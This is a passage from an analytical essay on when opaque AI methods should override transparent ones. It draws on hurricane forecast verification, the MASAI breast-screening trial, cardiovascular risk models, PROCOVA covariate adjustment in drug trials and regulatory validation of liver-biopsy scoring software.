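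| Share of the opaque method's errors that the transparent method also makes | Cases in dispute | Chance that the opaque method is right in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 75% |
| 15% (independent errors) | 18.5% | 77% |
| 33% | 16.7% | 80% |
| 60% | 14% | 86% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

In the four-to-one example, the opaque method passes the 80% threshold once the transparent method shares more than a third of its errors. But the more errors they share, the less reassuring their agreement is. Both are wrong in 0.75% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 3% if the transparent method shares 60% of the opaque method's errors.

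These are averages over all disputes, and the opaque method may do badly on the type of dispute at hand. Suppose the methods have disagreed on 370 of 2,000 past cases and the opaque one was right in 285 of them (77%). Suppose also that 60 of these disputes involved patients unlike those in the opaque method's training data, and that it was right in only 20 of the 60. For such patients, a decider should follow the transparent method. For everyone else, the opaque method was right in 265 of 310 disputes (85%) and should override the transparent one, even if wrongly following the opaque method would do four times as much harm as wrongly following the transparent one.

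Decision-makers therefore need to know how each method has performed on past disputes of the same kind, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show. They may need many such disputes. If the opaque method was right in 31 of 40, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 62% to 88%, so it's unclear whether the method passes an 80% threshold.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters can collect this kind of evidence because they learn within days whether a forecast was right. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead and issues a new forecast every six hours. After the season, it compares its own forecasts and those of various models with what the storms did.

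Conventional models start from measurements of the atmosphere and solve equations for how it moves. The newer AI models are neural networks that learn patterns from past storms and atmospheric data. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the forecaster Michael Lowry said they can seem like a "black box" because forecasters don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable.

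The centre first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results for that season, scoring every method on the same set of forecasts. For 2026, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. The table compares Google DeepMind's model with the centre's official forecast and other models.

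| Season and region | Track (where the storm goes) | Intensity (how strong it is) |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead | Official forecast best at 12 and 96 hours, and about level with DeepMind otherwise |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better than the official forecast from two to five days ahead | DeepMind the best single model up to two days ahead, physics-based hurricane models better after that |
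| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 | DeepMind better than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days | DeepMind about level with the official forecast, and a corrected blend of models best |

DeepMind's model predicted storm positions much more accurately than some physics-based models. In preliminary figures for the Atlantic in 2025, which McNoldy compiled and TechSpot reported, its five-day forecasts missed by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. But the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based model was nearly as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic at four and five days.

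The European centre also runs its own AI model. In 2025, this model predicted tracks better than the centre's physics-based model but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). "No skill" means that its errors were at least as large as those of a simple formula based on past storms. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the physics-based model also had little or no skill on intensity. In August 2026, the developers introduced a correction for the AI model's tendency to make storms too weak, which cut the intensity error by two thirds in tests on 2025 storms. They had not yet applied it to the centre's AI ensemble, a set of many slightly different runs on which forecasters rely more heavily.

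An official forecast is a human judgement that already draws on the output of DeepMind's model and other models, so the comparison is between DeepMind's model alone and people who could see its output. Forecasters would have done better on track at many time ranges if they had copied the model, but copying it would have gained them little or nothing on intensity.

The two methods gave different forecasts in October 2026, when Hurricane Isaias was in the Gulf. The physics-based models predicted a landfall farther west, towards Louisiana, while the AI models predicted one farther east. On 7 October, the National Hurricane Center moved its track east but kept it west of DeepMind's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). It also issued coastal watches because the models on the eastern side predicted a stronger and faster storm. The next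 morning, the center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) reported that the models were still split. The forecasters said they were relying on DeepMind and on a blend of models that corrects for past errors because these had been their best track guidance that year.

Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) gives preliminary scores for the forecasts. The American and European physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time to within a few hours. The European centre's AI ensemble also predicted the track much more accurately than its physics-based one. However, the official blend predicted intensity better than DeepMind did.

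This is close to what defenders of accuracy recommend. The forecasters gave an opaque model more weight than transparent ones because of its record, although nobody could explain why it was right. They had seen that record before the storm formed, so they weren't choosing the model because they liked its forecast. But they relied on it more for the storm's track than for its intensity, and never used it alone. Michael Brennan, the centre's director, told Meszaros that the centre blends the best models because every storm poses different problems.

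In two other storms, DeepMind's forecasts had low average errors but also had flaws that those averages didn't capture. For Hurricane Erin in 2025, DeepMind had the lowest average distance error but missed the timing of the turn out to sea, as Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) describes. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's errors were much lower than those of the official forecast. But its predictions jumped from run to run, and Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. The US centre deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials who must order an evacuation can't plan around a forecast that swings every six hours. The score used to compare methods therefore has to measure what the decision depends on, including timing and steadiness in cases like these.

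The evidence is also thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. The centre issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, but they covered only 13 storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports that the Atlantic was quiet in 2026 and the Pacific busy, so the second season adds more evidence about Pacific storms than about Atlantic ones. Still, two seasons with similar results for track forecasts are much better evidence than a drug regulator usually has about an opaque analysis.

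### Breast screening

Medical researchers can run a stronger kind of test because they can randomise patients between methods. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

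Screening detected 338 cancers in the group with AI support and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. These figures do not prove that the AI-supported readings were more accurate in a way that helps women, because some cancers found by screening grow too slowly to ever cause harm.

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, are a better check on what screening misses. Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2026) counted 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method met the investigators' preset standard for being no worse, which required the top of the confidence interval to be below 1.20. The trial didn't show that AI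 support reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1.

The same paper reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which may have been harmless. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come with many more false alarms.

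MASAI meets London's demand for a prospective comparison with standard care and is good evidence for using an opaque tool, but it doesn't show that the tool should override a radiologist. Radiologists still read every mammogram and decided whom to call back, while the software mainly determined how many radiologists read each one. To learn which should prevail, researchers would have to follow the women about whom the software and the radiologists disagreed.

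### Equal accuracy and different answers

Accuracy can settle the choice between methods only when one is more accurate, and in some fields many methods have tied. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks of individual patients* (2020), Li, Sperrin and colleagues compared 19 ways of predicting who would develop heart disease or have a stroke within ten years, using the records of 3.6 million patients in England. Most of the methods were machine learning and the rest were standard statistical models. Across the whole population they performed about equally well, with an AUC of around 0.87.

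The models often disagreed about individuals. For patients with a risk of about 10% according to QRISK3, the formula that English doctors use, a random forest estimated risks of 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network estimated 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 placed above 7.5%, 57.8% would have fallen below that threshold under another model. Where doctors use such a threshold to decide whom to offer a cholesterol drug, the choice of model would determine whether many patients are offered it.

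AUC can hide such differences because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. Halving every patient's predicted risk would leave it unchanged. Comparing predicted risks with the number of people who fell ill catches that error, but two models can both predict the average risk in each band correctly while putting different people in the bands.

Part of the spread came from an avoidable mistake in some of the machine-learning models, which counted patients who had left their doctor's practice as having stayed healthy and so predicted risks that were too low. The study is therefore poor evidence that AI models must disagree this much. But it shows that 19 methods with similar scores can't all be right about one patient, and that the scores don't identify which one is right.

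Newer models have made ties with simple methods less common on tabular data, where those methods used to be hard to beat. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets. It makes predictions for a new table of up to 10,000 rows in seconds, without further training. On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. A version from November 2025 accepts up to 50,000 rows.

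TabPFN's better scores weaken the claim that a transparent model will do just as well on data with meaningful columns. A developer who compares transparent models with older black boxes may now underestimate how much accuracy an opaque model can add. Because TabPFN needs little tuning, two analysts who use it also have fewer choices that could lead them to different predictions. But its scores are averages over many cases. A doctor can't use them to decide whether to rely on TabPFN or QRISK3 for a particular patient, unless someone has checked which was right about similar patients on whom the two disagreed.

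## The view that opaque AI belongs only where it cannot bias the result

A regulator can benefit from an opaque model's accuracy without knowing which patients the model is right about, as long as its mistakes cannot favour the drug or the placebo. On this view, the model should be used only where its errors would make the result less precise but not invalid, and a transparent method should still estimate the treatment effect. Both methods are then part of one planned analysis, so neither has to override the other.

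The best-developed example is prognostic covariate adjustment. A company called Unlearn has turned it into a procedure named PROCOVA, which would work like this in the blood-pressure trial:

1. Developers train a model, such as a neural network, on past patients who received placebo or usual care. They test it on other past patients and freeze it.

2. The investigators decide how many patients to recruit. They may recruit fewer if the model predicted well in the tests.

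3. Before treatment starts, the investigators record each patient's age, weight, starting pressure and other baseline data. From these, the model predicts the patient's pressure after twelve weeks on placebo. This prediction is the prognostic score, and patients who will receive the drug get one too.

4. After the trial, a statistician enters the score into an ordinary linear regression as a covariate, a characteristic for which the analysis adjusts:

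outcome = a + τ × treatment + b × score + error

Treatment is 1 for patients assigned to the drug and 0 for those assigned to placebo, and τ is the treatment effect. Any qualified person can check the regression, which uses the scores as one column of numbers, even though nobody can follow how the network arrived at them.

### Why bad predictions do not bias the estimate

In this regression, the estimated effect works out as:

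τ = (mean outcome on drug − mean outcome on placebo) − b × (mean score on drug − mean score on placebo)

The first bracket is the plain comparison between the groups, and the rest corrects for a chance difference between them. Suppose patients on the drug finish 2.2 millimetres lower than patients on placebo, although the network had predicted they would finish 1 millimetre higher. If b is 0.8, the estimated effect is −2.2 − 0.8 = −3, a benefit of 3 millimetres. The plain comparison understated the benefit because the drug group started with slightly worse prospects.

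The scores depend only on information from before treatment, and chance alone decides who gets the drug. The groups' mean scores therefore differ only by chance, in either direction, so the correction averages roughly zero over many trials. This is true however the model produces its scores. If the network predicts 10 millimetres too high for everyone, the error is in both means and cancels. If it is badly wrong about older patients, randomisation gives both groups a similar share of them. If the scores are pure noise, they will not correlate with the outcomes, so b and the correction will both be close to zero.

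The protection is slightly weaker in small trials, because the statistician estimates b from the same patients. Any regression that adjusts for age or weight has the same flaw, and the bias is usually negligible.

### How much precision a score adds

Let R be the correlation between the scores and the outcomes. The score then accounts for a share R² of the variation in outcomes, and the regression leaves the remaining 1 − R² unexplained. The variance of the estimated effect, which is the square of its standard error, is proportional to this unexplained variation divided by the number of patients. As a rule of thumb:

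variance with the score ÷ variance without it ≈ 1 − R²

A trial can therefore keep the same precision with about that fraction of the patients.

| R | Share of the variance that remains | Patients needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 300 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 144 |

When Unlearn asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to assess PROCOVA, it described correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 as realistic. The correlations in its own demonstration, which is included in EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), were lower. Unlearn trained models on records of people with early Alzheimer's disease and reanalysed a trial of an omega-3 fatty acid in 402 patients. On records held out of training, the correlation was 0.36 for a random forest and 0.43 for a deep learning model, which gives savings of 13% and 18% by the rule of thumb. Unlearn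 multiplied both correlations by 0.9 as a precaution, which reduces the savings to about 10% and 15%.

These savings are relative to a trial with no adjustment at all, but many trials already adjust for a few ordinary covariates. Unlearn's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021) gives a formula for the extra saving:

extra saving ≈ 1 − (1 − B²)/(1 − A²)

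A is the correlation of the ordinary covariates with the outcome, and B is the correlation of the score with the outcome. If A is 0.4 and B is 0.5, the ordinary covariates alone would cut the trial from 400 patients to 336, and the network would cut it to 300, an extra saving of 11%.

Unlearn also ran simulations in which it knew the true effect, with 10,000 trials of 500 patients for each scenario. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated effect, so lower figures are better. The score came from a random forest.

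| Scenario | No adjustment | Ordinary covariates only | Score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends on covariates in a straight line | 3.49 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Outcome depends on covariates in a curve | 7.73 | 5.11 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Treatment effect varies between patients | 5.54 | 2.98 | 2.32 | 2.19 |
| Trial patients differ from the training patients | 7.65 | 5.00 | 6.79 | 4.86 |

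The score helped most where a straight-line regression fitted badly. When the trial patients differed from the training patients, the score alone removed only 11% of the error, less than the ordinary covariates alone. But it never made the estimate worse than no adjustment, and using both was always at least as good as using either alone. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) also recommends using the score alongside the usual covariates in trials that measure survival time. In its simulations, the score introduced no bias even when the historical data were entirely irrelevant.

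### Letting the model learn from the trial itself

A frozen model can't adapt if the new patients differ from the old ones. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) is a more general method that lets analysts train the model on the trial's own data. It uses two predictions for each patient, one with the drug and one with placebo, and corrects them using the model's observed errors.

For patient i, let Xᵢ be the baseline data, Yᵢ the outcome, and m₁(Xᵢ) and m₀(Xᵢ) the predictions with the drug and with placebo. Let Aᵢ be 1 if the patient was in the drug group and 0 otherwise, and let e be the probability of assignment to the drug, which is 0.5 if the groups are equal. The estimate is an average over all n patients:

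τ = (1/n) Σ [ m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ) + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ))/e − (1 − Aᵢ)(Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ))/(1 − e) ]

The first two terms are the model's predicted effect, and the last two are the correction. Suppose the model predicts an average pressure of 130 with the drug and 140 with placebo, while the true averages are 138 and 140. The model then predicts a benefit of 10 millimetres, when the true benefit is 2. Patients on the drug finish 8 millimetres higher than predicted. They are half of the sample, so dividing by 0.5 scales their prediction errors up to the whole sample. The correction therefore lowers the estimated benefit by 8 millimetres, to 2.

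The correction works because the investigators set e and so know it exactly. Whatever a patient's characteristics, Aᵢ/e averages 1 over repeated randomisations. The formula therefore adds each prediction once and, on average, subtracts it once, so the prediction cancels. Better predictions only reduce the variance.

This argument assumes that the model made each prediction without having seen that patient's outcome. A flexible model can partly memorise the outcomes in its training data, so its errors on those patients would be too small and the correction would fall short. Analysts prevent this with cross-fitting. They might divide the patients into five groups, train the model on four and predict outcomes for the fifth, then repeat with each group held out in turn.

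Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) uses similar steps in a different order. The analyst predicts the outcomes, uses a small regression to shift the predictions until their weighted errors average zero, and averages the difference between each participant's shifted predictions with and without treatment. For a yes-or-no outcome, this keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (2025) argues that training a prognostic score inside the trial is a form of TMLE. Both AIPW and TMLE can estimate a marginal effect for yes-or-no outcomes, so the estimand doesn't depend on an opaque score.

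Some statisticians think that these methods make PROCOVA unnecessary. In EMA's *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022), Kelly Van Lancker and Stijn Vansteelandt agreed that PROCOVA controls type I error but recommended against using it. They argued that, in theory, historical data cannot improve on the trial's own data without untestable assumptions, even when historical patients outnumber trial patients. They conceded that small trials might benefit slightly, but expected differences between the historical and trial patients to cancel the benefit. EMA replied that a lack of evidence for a gain was not in itself a reason to recommend against PROCOVA.

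PROCOVA has an advantage in prespecification because the regulator can have the finished network before the first patient enrols. With AIPW or TMLE, the plan can specify only the training procedure, since the analyst trains the networks after the outcomes are in. *Acceptability of prognostic score covariate adjustment and Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (TMLE)* (Ratitch and Farjat, 2025) describes TMLE as more complex to implement than PROCOVA but able to reach the lowest possible variance in large trials. Regulators have been cautious about methods that adapt to the trial's data. Notes by the European industry statisticians' federation, EFSPI (2024), on a 2024 EMA meeting record scepticism about such methods, and FDA asks sponsors to discuss data-adaptive covariate selection with its reviewers.

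Investigators can also use a score before there are any outcomes. *Covariate-adaptive randomization using historical data and bootstrap-based inference* (2026) proposes training a model on historical data and assigning new patients so that the groups have similar predicted outcomes. A poor model would leave the groups less well balanced, but the assignment would still involve chance. The analyst has to account for this assignment method when calculating the uncertainty.

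### What regulators have accepted

In September 2022, EMA's committee for human medicines issued a qualification opinion accepting PROCOVA for phase 2 and 3 randomised trials (the middle and late stages of testing) with continuous outcomes such as blood pressure. EMA called PROCOVA "an acceptable statistical approach for primary analysis of clinical trials" because it is a special case of analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), the standard regression adjustment. EMA added that it did not mean to single out PROCOVA as the method to use.

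The opinion requires that the data behind the score be independent of the trial and that the plan fix the score completely, including its weights and scale. Investigators must measure all inputs at baseline and plan how to fill in missing ones. The sponsor must justify an advantage over ordinary covariate adjustment. EMA supports estimating R on data the model did not train on. If the sponsor recruits fewer patients because of the score, the trial must still be large enough for its other purposes, such as detecting side effects.

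Another condition applies because a score can affect validity. The model learned from untreated patients, so it may predict outcomes better on placebo than on the drug. The treated patients' outcomes then scatter more widely around the regression line. If the groups also differ in size, the usual standard error can be too small, and more than 5% of useless drugs may appear to have an effect. EMA accepts "robust" standard errors, which allow for unequal scatter, as a remedy. It also wants analysts to check whether the result depends on a few patients with extreme scores.

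EMA declined to qualify any procedure for building the prognostic model, so it accepted a way of using opaque scores without endorsing any particular score.

The US position is similar but less formal. FDA's 2023 guidance on covariates lets sponsors use earlier studies to form prognostic indices, and it treats linear adjustment as valid even if the regression does not describe the true relationships. But it expressly does not cover machine learning methods for adjustment. FDA rejected Unlearn's application to a pilot programme for new approaches because the existing guidance already covered PROCOVA, according to *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024), which reproduces the agency's comments. FDA agreed that adjusting for a prespecified covariate is valid if the developers derived it from independent external data, but added that PROCOVA might or might not be more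 precise than traditional adjustment.

These statements are compatible because in PROCOVA the machine learning happens before the trial, and the trial's own analysis is a linear regression. Daniel Rubin, an FDA statistician speaking personally, gave the same reasoning in a 2023 talk. He said that the analysis stays valid even if the external method is a "black box", and that only the gain in precision depends on how well the score predicts. The guidance leaves open whether a neural network can instead be trained on the trial's own outcomes.

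The score-adjusted analysis, like any other primary analysis, has to be in the plan. Otherwise, an analyst could pick the better of the unadjusted and adjusted results, which with R = 0.5 raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 7%.

### Whether a score has to be interpretable

According to minutes from EFSPI (2026), statisticians from Europe's medicines regulators and from industry met on 19 May 2026 and disagreed about combined scores, which the regulators call synthetic covariates. The regulators had seen few in submissions, and not many that used machine learning. They called the scores "problematic as they are not interpretable" and worried about their scientific purpose if every company brings its own.

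The industry side questioned why a score used only to improve precision should have to be interpretable. It also pointed out that sponsors can make a trial smaller in other ways, such as admitting a narrower range of patients or changing the outcome they measure. A score lets them keep the original range of patients and outcome, which may be better science.

The minutes list only two statisticians for the regulators, and their remarks are not formal EMA policy. In 2022 the agency had been less strict. When a commenter objected that nobody can fully understand all the covariates in a prognostic model, EMA replied that understanding them would be valuable but "is not a pre-requisite for application of a prognostic model".

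The mathematics supports the industry's narrow point. A trial can adjust for the hospital each patient attends even if nobody knows why patients do better at some hospitals than at others. The adjustment removes a chance imbalance, and randomisation protects the estimate from bias whether or not anyone can explain the covariate. The regulators have several reasonable concerns, but interpretable scores would not resolve most of them.

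The drug company MSD warned in 2022 that a developer could build many models and keep the one whose score gave the best result in the trial. EMA answered that the plan has to fix the score in advance. Readable scores would not remove the danger, because a developer could just as easily try ten simple formulas.

Outsiders also need to check the scores. Novartis asked how a sponsor could write a very complex score into a protocol and how anyone could independently replicate the analysis. Brandt, the German regulator's statistician, objected to proposals to keep the model confidential and give sponsors only the scores. Brandt said that everyone involved needs to understand the model and that it should be open to the public. A regulator who receives only the scores can't tell whether they were calculated from baseline data alone. If one input was a blood test from the second week of treatment,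 the scores could carry information about who took the drug, and adjusting for them could bias the result. To rule this out, the regulator needs the frozen model, dated records of the inputs and a way to rerun the calculation. The regulator can make these checks without understanding how the network works, so the problem is the model's secrecy rather than its opacity.

MSD raised a more unusual possibility, citing research showing that a developer can hide a mechanism in a model so that a slight change to any input changes the prediction. In a randomised trial, someone could use this to bias the result only if they altered baseline data after learning who had received the drug. Locking those data before treatment starts would prevent this.

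The regulators have stronger grounds for doubting smaller trials. If a side effect affects one patient in 100, a group of 200 patients on the drug has an 87% chance of including at least one case, and a group of 150 has a 78% chance. A small trial is also more likely to miss a real benefit if the score predicts less well than expected. Suppose a sponsor expects R = 0.5, recruits 300 patients instead of 400 and counts on an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the score turns out to be useless, the chance is about 68%. EFSPI's notes from 2024 describe a reduced sample size as the sponsor's risk, but patients share it, because they may lose a drug that works. Making the score readable would not help, but a sponsor could avoid the problem by keeping all 400 patients and using the score only to narrow the confidence interval.

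Interpretability matters more when someone wants to know which patients benefit. The regulators' side said that a strong covariate effect might mean a drug works differently across subgroups. If only patients with high scores benefited, a doctor would need to be able to calculate the score to act on this, and would have trouble judging whether it made medical sense. Unlearn's handbook warns that the main regression does not give unbiased estimates for subgroups, and recommends a separate adjusted analysis within each one. Investigators can therefore report the effect by age or disease stage without interpreting the score.

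It also matters when the effect is conditional on the score, as in logistic regression. Brandt objects to complex scores mainly in such models. For linear models, Brandt's slides tentatively suggest potential benefits and little harm. The industry's argument is therefore convincing for a linear regression with a frozen score that the regulator can rerun, but weaker when the score helps define the estimand or choose the patients.

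A shared score might satisfy both sides. The industry statisticians suggested federated learning, in which companies jointly train one model without pooling their patients' records. With a common published score, each sponsor would have less freedom to choose its own, and reviewers would see the same one repeatedly. EFSPI's *Charter* lists exploring this as a current activity, and still lists PROCOVA and the use of machine learning in trial analyses as open questions. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) scheduled work on a question-and-answer document about synthetic covariates to begin in 2026.

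### Where the protection of randomisation ends

The guarantee against bias holds only if the groups were assigned at random and the model uses only information from before treatment. An opaque model can bias the result if either condition fails, or if outcome data are missing or wrong.

In a trial with an external control group, investigators give everyone the drug and compare them with patients from elsewhere or with predictions of how they would have done without it. Suppose a model learned from patients treated ten years ago and predicts blood pressures that are 2 millimetres too high, because usual care has since improved. In a randomised trial, the predictions for both groups would contain this error, so it would cancel out. Without a placebo group, it does not cancel, and a useless drug appears to lower blood pressure by 2 millimetres. Recruiting more patients narrows the confidence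 interval but does not remove the error.

The term "digital twin" can hide this difference. Fisher uses it for a forecast of how a trial participant would fare in the control group. In PROCOVA, the forecast is a covariate and a real placebo group supplies the comparison. If the same forecast replaces the placebo group, the result depends directly on the forecast's accuracy. According to an EMA workshop report, randomised trials remain the primary basis for weighing benefits and risks, although external controls may provide evidence when randomisation is unfeasible. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that Europe has no specific guidance on external controls, and EMA expects to adopt some by mid-2027. Designs that add outside data to a randomised control group fall between the two cases, and EMA is leaving those to other documents.

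With observational data, such as ordinary medical records, doctors and patients choose the treatment, so nobody knows e, each patient's probability of receiving the drug. An analyst using AIPW has to estimate it from the records. In large samples, the treatment effect estimate is still right if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are right, but both can be wrong for the same reason. If doctors avoid giving a drug to frail patients and the records do not capture frailty, the drug will look better than it is. A more powerful model can fit the recorded data more closely, but it can't adjust for a cause of both treatment and outcome that the records do not capture, directly or indirectly.

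Missing outcomes can leave the groups in a randomised trial no longer comparable. Suppose 200 people take a useless drug and 200 take a placebo. In each group, half would finish with a blood pressure of 150 mmHg and half with 130, for an average of 140. In the drug group, side effects cause 40 of the 100 people who would have finished at 150 to leave. The remaining 160 average 137.5, so the drug appears to lower blood pressure by 2.5 mmHg. A prognostic score would correct this only to the extent that it predicted who would have finished at 150. If a network fills in the missing outcomes instead, its errors directly affect the estimate, and they may differ between the groups because people left for different reasons.

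Unlearn's Alzheimer's demonstration left out patients who had dropped out, and EMA said this would not be acceptable for regulatory purposes. FDA's guidance on covariates does not cover models that account for missing outcomes. Missing baseline data are much less dangerous. If the plan specifies how to fill them in without using anything measured after treatment began, mistakes make the score less accurate but affect both groups alike.

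When AI measures the outcome, its output is the quantity that the regression compares, rather than one covariate among several. Errors that are equally large on average in both groups may cancel in a difference of means. But in WAYFIND the drugs could change something else the software responds to, and randomisation does not remove that risk because the change would happen after treatment begins.

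The same kind of model can therefore be safe in one role and risky in another. A 2021 query in material from the Dutch medicines regulator CBG-MEB (2023) concerned when trials in liver cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, could adjust for a deep learning score from tissue slides. If the tissue comes from surgery before randomisation, a misreading only reduces precision. But if a network reads slides taken at the end of the trial to decide who improved, a misreading can create an apparent benefit or hide a real one.

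## Whether an opaque method can be validated when the true answer is never observed

A regulator needs evidence that a neural network's answers are right before letting it read biopsies or estimate a drug's benefit. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against each storm, and screening programmes can check theirs against the cancers that appear later. A drug trial doesn't provide such a check, because a treatment effect is the difference between how patients fare on the drug and how the same patients would have fared without it, and investigators see only one of these outcomes for each patient. Even recorded outcomes, such as liver scarring, often depend on one person's reading of a slide.

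People who want the more accurate method to govern reply that indirect tests can still build up a track record. Sceptics answer that every such test uses a substitute for the true answer, and a method can do well on the substitute but still get the true answer wrong. Reviewers who doubt the tests can examine a transparent method's steps, but they have little besides the tests to judge an opaque one, so what each test can show matters a great deal.

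### Agreement with an unreliable reference

The usual test compares a new method with a reference standard, the best answer available. Suppose the reference standard for whether a patient's liver has improved is right in 85% of cases. A perfect method will disagree with it whenever the reference is wrong, so the two will agree in only 85% of cases. The table compares the perfect method with methods that are right 85% of the time.

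| New method | How often it is right | Share of the reference's errors it repeats | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Ordinary, with independent errors | 85% | 15% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary, with partly shared errors | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Ordinary, with the same errors | 85% | 100% | 100% |

When the reference contains mistakes, a method that copies half of them looks as good as a perfect one, and a method that copies all of them looks better. This is a particular danger for AI because developers often train and test a network on the same kind of human readings.

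If the errors are independent, an analyst can correct for the unreliable reference. Let r be the reference's accuracy and g its agreement with the new method:

accuracy of the new method = (g − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

If the reference is correct 85% of the time (r = 0.85), a method that agrees with it in 74.5% of cases is 85% accurate, and one that agrees in 85% of cases is 100% accurate. But the analyst has to know r, which would take a better reference, and has to assume that the method's errors are independent of the reference's. Training the method on human readings undermines that assumption.

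Investigators can also improve the reference by using several readers. If three readers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time, but using a panel does not remove mistakes that all its members make.

### Testing software that scores liver biopsies

AIM-MASH, the program researchers ran on the stored ATLAS slides, has gone through the most thorough regulatory test of this kind, under its older name, AIM-NASH. PathAI developed it, and the company's software also read the WAYFIND biopsies. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the program and the evidence for it.

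AIM-NASH scores four features of a liver biopsy: fat, inflammation, ballooning (swelling of injured cells) and fibrosis (scarring, staged from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis). Some of its neural networks label each pixel of the slide, and others turn the labelled map into scores. The labelling networks were trained on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, and the scoring networks on the scores of 10 pathologists. During training, the scoring networks estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, and the finished program leaves those tendencies out. This can remove one pathologist's bias, but not an error that all ten share.

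Pathologists often disagree about the same biopsy. EMA cites a study of 678 biopsies in which they gave the same fibrosis stage only 51% of the time. When the same pathologist read a slide twice, the inflammation grades matched 55% of the time. EMA suspected that this study was a worst case, since others had found better agreement, but no study found near-perfect agreement on every feature.

In the main test, PathAI used about 1,500 biopsies from trials of three drugs. For the reference score, two expert pathologists read each slide and a third broke ties. PathAI then measured how well other pathologists agreed with this panel, with and without the software. The table gives weighted kappas, which measure agreement and give partial credit for near misses. A kappa of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The last column comes from a separate study, in which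 two panels of three experts scored the same 100 biopsies.

| Feature | Pathologist alone and panel | Pathologist with AIM-NASH and panel | One expert panel and another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The software clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists disagree most. With its help, a single pathologist agreed with the panel about as well as two panels agree with each other. The comparison is rough because the studies used different biopsies, but it suggests that a test against panels could hardly detect further improvement on these features.

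The software made almost no difference to agreement on fibrosis. PathAI only had to show that agreement was not worse by more than 0.1, and it did. WAYFIND's patients had cirrhosis, so their fibrosis improved only if it fell below stage 4. Pathologists with AIM-NASH had a kappa of 0.75 for telling stage 4 from the lower stages, compared with 0.71 for pathologists alone, a difference that chance could explain. The tests therefore don't establish that the software reads fibrosis more accurately than a pathologist does, which would be needed to justify preferring its result on WAYFIND.

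AIM-NASH stages fibrosis much more consistently than pathologists do. Its stages agreed 93% of the time when technicians scanned the same slides on three different days, and 87% of the time when three laboratories scanned them. Pairs of pathologists agreed 62% of the time. Consistency is different from accuracy, since a program that put every biopsy at stage 3 would be perfectly consistent.

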